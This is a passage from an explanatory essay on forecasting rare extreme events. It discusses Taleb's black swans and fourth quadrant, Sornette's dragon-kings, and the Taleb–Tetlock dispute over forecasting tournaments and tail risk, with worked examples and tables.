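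Extreme value theory gave a more reasonable estimate of about once a century, but this was partly luck. Danielsson used 1,000 days of data, which reached back to the volatile months before the limit began in 2011. With only the last 500 days, all from when the limit was in force, the same method gave once in about 4,900 years. Neither estimate took into account that a central bank was holding the price in place.

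The GARCH model with Student-t shocks then overestimated the risk. Its 1% value at risk on a €1,000 position rose from €2.10 on the day of the announcement to €218 two business days later. Danielsson argues that the franc's jump contained almost no information about its later moves, because the gap between the official limit and the market's price had closed.

Jean-Pierre Danthine, vice-chairman of the Swiss National Bank's governing board, said the end of the limit had been "absolutely certain" to come and called traders who thought it unpredictable "narrow-minded", according to *SNB's Danthine* from Risk.net. This is a little unfair to the traders, because knowing that a policy must end someday is much easier than knowing the date. But they could have given the event a probability, which a model fitted only to daily prices could not do.

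Most theories of uncertainty start with a list of possible outcomes and assign each a likelihood. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016), in *Unknowns, Black Swans and the risk/uncertainty distinction*, discuss possibilities that are missing from the list because nobody has imagined them, and so cannot be given a probability. They connect these to Taleb's black swans and to the "unknown unknowns" that former US defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld made famous. For most people, the September 11 attacks were close to being such a possibility. Taleb argues that the attacks succeeded only because the risk was not reasonably conceivable the day before. Otherwise, he reasons, airlines would have had locked, bulletproof cockpit doors.

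### What a forecast interval can include

A Student-t interval can allow for a larger move in a variable the forecaster already measures, whatever the cause. If the wholesaler's interval is wide enough to include another residual of −12, it will contain a drop of that size whether a strike or a flood causes it. But if a contaminated shipment makes customers ill, the main loss may come from lawsuits, which no interval for crates sold can include.

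Changes in the rules also limit the coverage of any interval based on past errors. Let q be the miss rate while the rules hold, and ε the chance in each period that they change. If a change always causes a miss, then

actual miss rate = (1 − ε) × q + ε

| Nominal coverage | Actual miss rate, ε = 0.1% | Actual miss rate, ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.1% | 6.0% |
| 99% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 99.9% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

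Choosing a better error distribution can correct q, but it doesn't change ε, the chance of a change. If ε is 1%, the 95% interval is still nearly right, but the 99.9% interval misses eleven times as often as intended. The miss rate of the most extreme intervals therefore depends mostly on events that are missing from the residuals.

A forecaster who can identify a possible change in advance can sometimes include it in the forecast. Suppose an analyst in 2014 gave the Swiss franc's limit a 20% chance of ending within a year. That averages less than 0.1% a day, so a correct 99% interval for the next day could leave out the resulting jump entirely, but a correct 95% interval for the next year would have to include at least some of the possible jumps. The analyst would still have to estimate the 20% from economics and politics, because exchange rates from the period of the limit contain no example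 of its end.

### Predictable properties, unpredictable events

Taleb also says that understanding a distribution well does not make its individual events predictable. Taleb and colleagues write that some events have "stable and well-known properties, yet they do not lend themselves to prediction". They call confusion over this point the central misunderstanding of *The Black Swan*.

For example, suppose daily returns are independent and follow a Student-t distribution with ν = 3. A decade of 2,500 trading days should contain about eight moves larger than 5 standard deviations, and 95% of decades will contain between 3 and 14. An investor can plan for that many moves but can't predict their dates, because the chance of one on any given day is 0.32%, whatever happened the day before.

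For some decisions, the date of an extreme event hardly matters. Taleb and colleagues give the example of the Netherlands, where engineers use extreme value theory to estimate extreme sea levels, including levels higher than any on record, and design dykes for them. The engineers need to know how high the water might get, but not when the flood will come.

Real returns are somewhat more predictable than independent draws because volatility clusters. Taleb plots the large moves in 43 economic series against those of the following year and finds that past extremes do not appear to predict future ones, although ordinary variation in one period does predict ordinary variation in the next. This is consistent with the success of GARCH, which forecasts the size of typical moves over the next days or weeks. A year is a long time for a burst of volatility to last, and totals that depend on a few huge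 moves are very noisy.

### The fourth quadrant

With his "fourth quadrant", Taleb tries to mark where statistical forecasts are safe to use. He combines the type of tail with the type of payoff, which is what the forecaster or client stands to gain or lose. A simple payoff depends only on whether something happens, as in a fixed bet on an election. A complex payoff also depends on how large the event is, as in insurance or an investment made with borrowed money.

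| | Simple payoff | Complex payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | extremely safe | safe |
| Fat or unknown tails | safe | dangerous (the fourth quadrant) |

Complex payoffs are dangerous with fat tails because there is no typical size for an extreme event. For a power law with tail index α above 1, the average loss among those larger than K is

average loss beyond K = K × α/(α − 1)

With α = 3, this is 1.5 times K, however large K is. Under a normal distribution, losses beyond a high threshold are usually only just beyond it. The next table compares the normal distribution with falls in Taleb's 43 series, measured in mean deviations. The mean deviation is the average distance from the mean, which for a normal distribution is about 0.8 standard deviations.

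| Falls larger than | Average size, normal | Average size, Taleb's data | Number of falls in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 8,676 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 1,415 |
| 10 | 10.2 | 14.7 | 95 |
| 20 | 20.1 | 38.8 | 11 |

The last row is based on only 11 falls, but the pattern is already clear in the earlier rows. A forecaster can therefore be right that a crisis is coming and still lose badly. Taleb gives the example of the investment bank Morgan Stanley, which predicted a credit crisis but lost heavily because it had not anticipated how large the damage would be.

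Taleb advises leaving the fourth quadrant by changing the payoff, since nobody can change the distribution. For example, an insurer can cap its payments. An investor can use what Taleb calls a barbell, keeping 90% of a portfolio in short-term government debt and putting the rest into very risky assets, which limits the loss to about 10%.

A cap limits the loss from a forecasting error, but it may not make the forecast much better. In the earlier example of an insurer that pays losses above 20 in full, the expected cost was about 27 times as high with a tail index of 2 as with an index of 3. If the insurer pays at most 40 per loss, the ratio is still about 22, because most of the error comes from how often losses exceed 20. Simple payoffs have the same limitation. Taleb lists them as safe in his table because a wrong forecast loses only the stake, but the estimated probability of a remote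 event can still be badly wrong. He also warns that many capped claims together can produce a loss almost as large as an uncapped one.

The boundary is also less sharp than it looks in the table. Taleb tells forecasters to avoid predicting "remote payoffs", though not necessarily ordinary ones. A bank has a complex payoff and fat tails, but only its most remote losses, such as the one-in-10,000 loss discussed earlier, belong in the danger zone.

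### Dragon-kings, perfect storms and unknown knowns

Other researchers have divided up extreme events differently. *On the meaning of and relationship between dragon-kings, black swans and related concepts* (Glette-Iversen and Aven, 2021) reviews the main terms because their relationship was still unclear after considerable research.

Didier Sornette, a physicist who studies financial crises, uses "dragon-king" for an event even larger than the power law for the other events would suggest. A separate mechanism produces it, usually self-reinforcing growth. Paris, for example, is several times larger than the sizes of other French cities would imply, which Sornette attributes to centuries of centralized government. Because the mechanism is different, there may be warning signs before the event.

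In markets, Sornette looks for dragon-kings in runs of losses rather than in single days. Suppose an index falls 10% in a day about once every four years, or one trading day in 1,000. If the days were independent, three such falls in a row would happen about once in 4 million years. Crashes of that size have happened repeatedly, and Sornette concludes that large losses become dependent on each other during a crash.

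That conclusion is sound, but the dependence need not come from a special class of event. If one 10% fall raised the chance of another the next day to one in 20, the wait for three in a row would drop from 4 million years to 1,600 years. Volatility clustering can produce some of this dependence, so a run that looks like an outlier if days are independent may look much less unusual under a model with changing volatility.

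Sornette's dispute with Taleb is partly about words. *Prediction* (2010) presents dragon-kings as a refutation of the black-swan idea, which it takes to mean that extreme events come from the tail of a power law without any warning. By Taleb's definition, an event from a known power law would be a grey swan, and a dragon-king can be a black swan for anyone who missed the signs. The substantive disagreement is about how often useful signs exist. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), by Sornette, cites successful warnings before the 2006 peak in US house prices and before major falls in Chinese stocks. These successes are hard to judge without a count of false alarms, as with the crash forecaster in the earlier example.

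Risk analysts pay more attention to where the uncertainty comes from. *On "Black Swans" and "Perfect Storms"* (Paté-Cornell, 2012) links black swans to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and perfect storms to aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness. In a perfect storm, several familiar conditions combine in a rare way. For example, three independent conditions that each occur in 10% of years coincide about once in 1,000 years. An analyst can estimate how often such a combination occurs from ordinary data, as long as the estimate accounts for any dependence between the conditions. Paté-Cornell complains that both terms have become excuses for waiting until after an accident to manage a risk.

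Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment and management*, defines a black swan as an extreme event that is surprising relative to someone's knowledge, and includes three cases:

- unknown unknowns, which nobody has thought of
- unknown knowns, which other people know about but the observer does not
- known events that the observer considers too improbable to happen

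By this scheme, September 11 was an unknown known, because the attackers knew about it. The end of the franc's limit was mostly a known event that traders had dismissed. Jore's other example of a known event with a negligible probability is a flood expected once in 1,000 years. A town has only a 3% chance of such a flood in 30 years, so its residents may reasonably be surprised by one. An insurer covering 1,000 towns with independent risks should expect an average of one a year.

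## Is the black swan a useful guide for forecasters?

The black-swan idea can help people decide which losses to limit, but it gives a forecaster no probabilities. Someone who accepts Taleb's whole argument still doesn't know how wide to make next month's interval, or whether a pandemic deserves more preparation than a currency crisis. Taleb thinks critics who want such numbers have missed the point. The disagreement is sharpest over forecasting tournaments, where people compete to give the most accurate probabilities for world events.

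### A label without a probability

People can call an event a black swan only after it has surprised them, so nobody can list the next one as a risk and give it a probability. The psychologist Philip Tetlock pointed out in a class published by Edge (2015) that US intelligence officials try to anticipate black swans in their *Global Trends* reports. But anyone who has read about an event there should no longer find it wholly unexpected.

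The idea is also hard to test, because no record of outcomes could count against the claim that extreme surprises sometimes happen. By contrast, if a forecaster's 99% intervals cover only 90% of outcomes over a long record, something is wrong with the intervals.

Taleb replies that prediction was never the aim. In a 2012 passage quoted in *When Black Swans Aren't* (Werther, 2013), he says that people who hoped for better ways to predict black swans had misunderstood him. He wants "things that gain from volatility, variability, stress and disorder" instead. This is a good answer for an investor, who can choose what to own, but it is less useful to a central bank or the wholesaler, who need a forecast regardless.

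### An excuse for foreseeable failures

Werther, a professor of strategic management at Temple University who wrote for actuaries and insurers, accepts that true black swans exist but thinks people could have foreseen many of the events that get the name. Werther warns that managers who believe nobody can foresee such events will stop learning how to foresee them, and will have an acceptable excuse when they miss one. The Society of Actuaries' *When Black Swans Aren't* (2013) includes an announcement of a longer version of the argument.

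Werther's evidence that forecasters can do better is thin. One example is Nate Silver's correct forecast of every state in the 2012 US presidential election, but elections are regular events with plenty of polls. Werther also says that some forecasters foresaw events Taleb calls unpredictable, but without a count of their false alarms, this could be luck. Werther recommends combining insights from many disciplines, because any single model is most likely to mislead at its statistical extremes. This advice is sensible, but Werther reports no measured improvement in accuracy from following it.

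The complaint about excuses is stronger. When Goldman Sachs reported 25-sigma moves in 2007, and when the Swiss franc jumped in 2015, an observer who looked beyond recent prices could have seen that large losses were possible. Taleb could answer that people who excused these losses as black swans misused the idea, since a surprise may be the observer's own fault. But his definition makes this misuse easy, because it requires only that the observer's past gave no convincing sign of the event. A bank reviewing a loss should therefore ask separately whether it could have learned of the danger with reasonable effort.

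### Forecasting the consequences instead

Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner argue that people can often foresee an event's consequences even when they can't foresee the event. Shortform's *A Black Swan Event* summarizes their example, in which the September 11 attacks were a turning point mainly because of the decade of war and the overhaul of air travel security that followed. That response could have been predictable even if the details of the attacks were not.

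The argument works better for some consequences than for others. On September 12, 2001, an analyst could reasonably have forecast tighter airport security and military action in Afghanistan. The invasion of Iraq eighteen months later was much harder to foresee. When most of an event's impact comes from how governments react, those reactions can be as hard to predict as the event itself.

A recent experiment with AI language models suggests that the size of a consequence is harder to judge than its direction. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to forecast games of Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations compete. The researchers then revealed one true fact about the later course of a game and asked again. When the fact clearly mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they misjudged the size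 of the change so badly that, on average, their new forecasts were no better than the old ones. This is only indirect evidence about Tetlock and Gardner's claim, because the experiment tested models rather than people and the revealed facts were not black swans.

### The quarrel over forecasting tournaments

The quarrel began with a joint paper by Taleb and Tetlock (2013), *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*. They separated yes/no forecasts ("binaries") from open-ended exposures ("vanilla"). For example, whether a war breaks out is a binary, while its cost is vanilla. They wrote that most real exposures are vanilla, and that black swans and model errors affect these far more than binaries.

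Tetlock's research team was then competing in tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Participants gave probabilities for geopolitical questions, and Tetlock called the most accurate participants superforecasters. In their 2020 paper on pandemics, Taleb and colleagues called superforecasting a "masquerade". They argued, as mentioned earlier, that the chance of passing a threshold doesn't reveal the size of the loss. They also said that using "sports-like" tournaments instead of extreme value theory to assess tails violates elementary probability theory.

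Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments had never tried to assess tails. IARPA wanted better probabilities from its analysts on questions that would soon have an answer, because forecasters learn from quick feedback. Experts therefore chose questions with an estimated probability between 10% and 90%, such as whether the Assad regime in Syria would collapse in 2013. On more than 400 questions over four years, the team's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors, which included a prediction market for intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

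They also pointed out that *The Black Swan* had praised Tetlock's earlier tournaments, which used the same Brier score, for showing how badly political experts forecast. If the score can show that experts forecast badly, it can also show that other people forecast well.

### What forecasting skill is worth for rare events

Tetlock and colleagues estimate that, to catch half of the events that happen, superforecasters would have to raise a false alarm for about 16% of the events that don't, and regular forecasters for about 31%. The value of these alarms depends heavily on how common the events are.

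| Share of events that happen | False alarms per event caught, superforecasters | False alarms per event caught, regular forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 32 | 61 |
| 0.1% | 320 | 620 |

In the last row, one of 1,000 possible events happens, and the forecasters have an even chance of catching it. Superforecasters also raise about 160 false alarms among the other 999, or about 320 for each event caught. Their skill halves false alarms at every frequency, but many remain when events are very rare.

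The table assumes that skill is the same for rare events as for common ones, which may be too generous. Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall toward zero as events become rarer. They add that neither side knew how rare an event has to be before this happens, because nobody had tested it.

### Does precaution need probabilities?

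Taleb and colleagues recommend precaution for risks that can multiply and threaten a whole system, such as a pandemic. They want evidence of no harm before accepting such a risk, and they would act before better data arrive. They also say some risk claims are "frivolous" and don't deserve this precaution.

Tetlock and colleagues think this concession defeats the argument, because anyone who dismisses a claim as frivolous has judged it too improbable to matter, even without naming a number. If precaution didn't exclude such claims, a vocal group with a worst-case story could block any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva.

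Taleb's filter removes some claims without requiring a probability estimate. Car accidents fail the test however common they are, because one accident doesn't cause thousands more, whereas one infected person can infect many others. The filter works less well for a new technology, because people may disagree about whether its harm could multiply. It also doesn't rank the threats that pass. In both situations, a decision-maker needs some judgment of probability, and Tetlock has the better argument on this point.

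Tetlock and Taleb disagree less about COVID-19. Tetlock and colleagues call it a "grayish" swan, because microbiology textbooks had warned of such a pandemic twenty years earlier and warning signs had increased in autumn 2019. Taleb and two of his co-authors need not all have forecast the pandemic's date for their argument to work. Two of them were already calling for early action in January 2020.

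Tetlock and Taleb disagree about what their 2013 paper means. Tetlock cites it as recognizing that their two approaches complement each other, while Taleb says it means the exact opposite for fat-tailed variables. According to its abstract, using binary bets to hedge vanilla exposures can be "disastrous". That supports Taleb on hedging, but it doesn't show that probabilities are useless for other decisions.

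### How much does a probability say about the loss?

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, restated the mathematical objection. Let P(x) be the probability of a loss above x, and K the threshold in a yes/no question. The expected loss from events beyond K is

K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity

The first term is the answer if every event beyond K causes a loss of exactly K. The second adds the amounts by which losses exceed K. Under a power law, the integral comes to K × P(K)/(α − 1). The total is P(K) times the average loss beyond K given earlier:

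expected loss from events beyond K = K × P(K) × α/(α − 1)

| Tail | Expected loss divided by K × P(K) |
|---|---|
| Normal, threshold at 3 sigma | 1.09 |
| α = 5 | 1.25 |
| α = 3 | 1.5 |
| α = 2 | 2 |
| α = 1.5 | 3 |
| α = 1.1 | 11 |

Under the normal distribution, treating every loss as equal to K makes little difference to the expected loss. With a tail exponent of α = 1.1, it leaves out ten-elevenths of the expected loss. If α is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite unless losses have an upper limit.

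Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, uses this factor to question the well-known psychological finding that people overestimate small risks. Someone who gives a high figure for deaths from floods or botulism may be thinking of how severe such events can be. With α = 1.1, a person who included severity would seem to overestimate the probability by a factor of 11. This explanation can't cover experiments with a single fixed payoff, and Taleb accepts that those results may be robust, but he objects to applying them to open-ended risks.

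### When the tail index is known

Suppose an insurer has a 2% chance each year of a loss above $100 million. The expected loss from such events is $3 million a year if α is 3 and $22 million if α is 1.1. If a better forecast raises the probability to 4%, the expected loss doubles in both cases, to $6 million and $44 million.

Taleb and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they write that predicting the probability well "provides no information" about the expected loss. If α and K are fixed, the expected loss is proportional to the probability, so an insurer that knows α can calculate one exactly from the other. This calculation fails only if α is at most 1 and losses have no limit.

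### When the tail index is unknown

In the earlier example, losses follow a power law starting at 1, and an insurer pays any loss above 20 in full. Most of the uncertainty about the insurer's cost comes from how often losses exceed 20.

The next table shows how much expected costs differ between two possible tail indices, depending on what the insurer does. A reliable probability here means the insurer knows exactly how often losses exceed 20. The cap limits the insurer's payment to 40 per loss.

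| What the insurer has | Ratio of costs, α = 2 against 3 | Ratio of costs, α = 1.1 against 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 27 | 2,170 |
| A cap | 22 | 360 |
| A reliable probability | 1.33 | 7.3 |
| Both | 1.09 | 1.2 |

A reliable probability removes far more of the uncertainty about the expected cost than the cap does. With the fattest tail, though, the expected cost is still uncertain by a factor of seven when the probability is known, and adding the cap removes most of that remaining uncertainty. The cap helps because it limits the size of a loss, whereas the probability only measures how often losses occur. Tetlock's methods and Taleb's advice can work well together here, if forecasters can provide a reliable probability for such a rare loss.

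Even if the probability is right, using a single best guess for α underestimates the expected loss. Suppose α is equally likely to be 1.2 or 2.8. The factors are 6 and 1.56, which average 3.8, but the factor for the average α of 2 is only 2. An insurer that used α = 2 would set aside little more than half of what it should. Taleb shows that this happens in general, because the factor rises much more when α falls than it drops when α rises by the same amount.

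### When the probability points the wrong way

The probability and the expected payoff can also move in opposite directions if the shape of the distribution changes. Taleb's example uses a lognormal distribution with a fixed mean. Suppose a new company's expected value stays at 100 while its value becomes more uncertain.

| Standard deviation of the logarithm | Chance of a value above 100 | Part of the expected value from outcomes above 100 |
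|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 60 |
| 2 | 16% | 84 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 98 |

A forecaster who correctly sees that success has become less likely could wrongly conclude that successful outcomes now contribute less to the company's value. Venture capital investors care mostly about the last column.

Another of Taleb's examples is a fund that earns 1 − x² each day, where x is the day's price move in standard deviations. The fund correctly predicts that the average move over seven days will be below 1. If five days have a move of 1 and two have none, the average is 0.71 and the fund gains 2. If six days have no move and one has a move of 5, the average is the same, but the fund loses 18. Taleb compares this to XIV, an investment product that bet against volatility and collapsed after volatility jumped in February 2018.

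These examples show that a forecaster has to choose the question to fit the payoff. The fund should have asked for the chance of a move above 3 or 4, or for a whole density forecast. Tetlock and colleagues agree that assessing a tail requires continuous distributions and different scores, so this criticism applies more to careless use of yes/no questions than to tournaments in general.

### From a probability to a size

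*The Probability Conflation* also contains a new result about the reverse calculation. An engineer designing a dyke starts from an acceptable probability of flooding and needs the water level that goes with it. For a power law with scale L, the level is

K = L × P^(−1/α)

Halving P raises K by 26% if α is 3 and by 88% if α is 1.1. Taleb and colleagues let the estimate of P follow a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has parameters a and b. They find that the average K is infinite if α is 1/a or less. A small, bounded error in the probability can therefore lead to an unbounded error in the size.

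The average K is infinite only if P has a good chance of being almost zero. If every value of P between 0 and 1 is equally likely, a is 1 and the average K is infinite for any α up to 1. But few forecasters know that little about P. With a = 5 and b = 495, P averages 1% with a standard deviation of 0.44 percentage points. Even at α = 1.1, the average K is then only 21% higher than K would be if P were exactly 1%. The result is therefore a much more serious warning for forecasters with almost no idea of the probability than for those with a decent estimate.

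### How well do people judge very small probabilities?

The usual scores are poor measures of skill with rare events. Forecasting 0.1% for an event with a 1% chance worsens the expected Brier score no more than forecasting 50.9% for an event with a 50% chance. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. Perfect foresight on all the 5% events would improve the overall score only from 0.149 to 0.125. The log score penalizes errors on rare events much more, and Tetlock and colleagues suggest it for tail risks.

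Even with a better scoring method, testing forecasts of rare events takes a lot of data. It takes about 1,000 independent questions to tell reliably whether events that a forecaster rates at 1% happen 1% or 2% of the time. For events rated at 0.01%, it takes about 100,000 to tell whether they happen 0.01% or 0.02% of the time.

There is some evidence that people can distinguish between probabilities near zero. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017) used forecasts from a large geopolitical tournament to test what precise probabilities add. Jeffrey Friedman, one of its authors, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that forecasters gained most from precision when they described very small probabilities. The difference between 5% and 2% can matter a great deal for policy. But 2% is far above the one-in-10,000 risks in the dispute with Taleb.

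Predicting rare changes decades ahead is harder to study because researchers have to wait for the outcomes. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would get nuclear weapons and whose borders would change. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons, up to 25 years ahead, but not on borders. The samples were small, and the researchers had chosen subjects in which 5% to 25% of cases changed over 25 years. The results are evidence against the view that all long-range forecasting is hopeless, but they don't cover events in the far tail.

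### The existential-risk tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters gave forecasts about threats to humanity such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. Although the participants had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, neither group changed the other's views much. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when accurate feedback is far away. They also acknowledge that even skilled forecasters can anticipate only so much about rare or unprecedented events.

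The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by September 2025. Individually, neither group beat a simple rule that predicted no change. The rule did well partly because many questions were about improbable events that didn't happen. Such a rule can be very accurate for years and then fail completely when the one event that matters occurs.

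Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probability that each assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

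A 2.3% event should happen about once in 43 tries, so one such miss proves little. If the four outcomes were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But faster progress in AI would raise all four scores together, so the evidence is much weaker than that. It still suggests that the superforecasters shared a large error despite their good record on ordinary questions.

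Short-term accuracy was also nearly uncorrelated with people's views on long-term risks, so a policymaker can't yet choose between a 1% and a 10% estimate of the chance of catastrophe this century by checking whose recent forecasts were best. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend.

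### Rare events in simulated worlds

Simulations avoid the shortage of rare events because researchers can replay the same world many times. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee and colleagues ran a city simulator 1,000 times from each of 30 starting points and counted how often each event occurred. This gave them 940 questions about events with an estimated probability of 5% or less, averaging 1.5%. All 24 AI models overestimated these probabilities, with average forecasts from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated less, but none did better than a constant forecast of 5%, which had the advantage of being based on the set's 5% upper limit.

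In Freeciv, the models overestimated the chance of rare yes/no events but forecast quantities too low. At a horizon of 150 turns, 56% of outcomes exceeded the models' 75% quantile, when at most 25% should. This fits Taleb's warning that a forecaster can overestimate a probability and still underestimate the loss. Human forecasters may not share these errors. Researchers could find out within days by giving them the same questions, whereas a real-world test would take centuries.

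### Limit exposure or set priorities?

Taleb advises limiting the exposure, as he does for the fourth quadrant. For pandemics, he and his colleagues favor cheap early measures, such as face masks, quarantines for travelers from far away and fewer events at which one person can infect many others. Tetlock and colleagues agree that societies should prepare much more for systemic risks. But preparation quickly becomes expensive, so governments have to choose which threats to prepare for, and better probability estimates can improve that choice.

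They ask what a US president would have done in autumn 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. Taleb and colleagues ask in return whether refining the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference. In both cases, the new probability changes a decision if it crosses the point at which acting becomes worthwhile.

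Suppose a measure costs $2 billion a year and would prevent a tenth of the losses in any pandemic that costs more than $500 billion. It pays for itself on average if

probability × 0.1 × $500 billion × α/(α − 1) is at least $2 billion

| Tail index of losses | Lowest yearly probability at which the measure pays |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% |
| 1.5 | 1.3% |
| 1.1 | 0.36% |

If α is 3, a president should reject the measure at 1% and buy it at 10%, so the briefing is extremely valuable. If α is 1.1, the measure was already worth buying at 1%, and waiting for a better forecast would only have delayed it. A move from 15% to 17% doesn't change the president's decision in either case, but an insurer should raise the premium by about 13%.

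The calculation supports Taleb's preference for cheap measures against very fat-tailed risks, because they are worth their cost even when the probability is low. But if α is 1 or less and losses have no limit, the expected loss is infinite, so the calculation justifies any cost at any probability above zero. A government can't follow that rule for several threats at once. Capping the loss, for example at the size of the population or the economy, makes the expected loss finite, so the decision depends on the probability again.

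Taleb and colleagues object that averages are the wrong guide when a single loss could prevent any further bets, as in Russian roulette. They are right that someone who repeatedly faces a risk of ruin should not treat it as one bet among many. But the strength of their argument also depends on how likely ruin is. If the years are independent, a 1% chance of ruin each year becomes a 63% chance over a century, while a one-in-a-million chance becomes 0.01%.

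The wholesaler faces a smaller version of the same choice. Liability insurance against a contaminated shipment is worth buying even if the wholesaler has only a rough idea of the risk, as long as the premium is low and a lawsuit could close the business. Renting a second warehouse at another port in case of a dock strike costs money every month, so whether to rent one depends on how often strikes happen.
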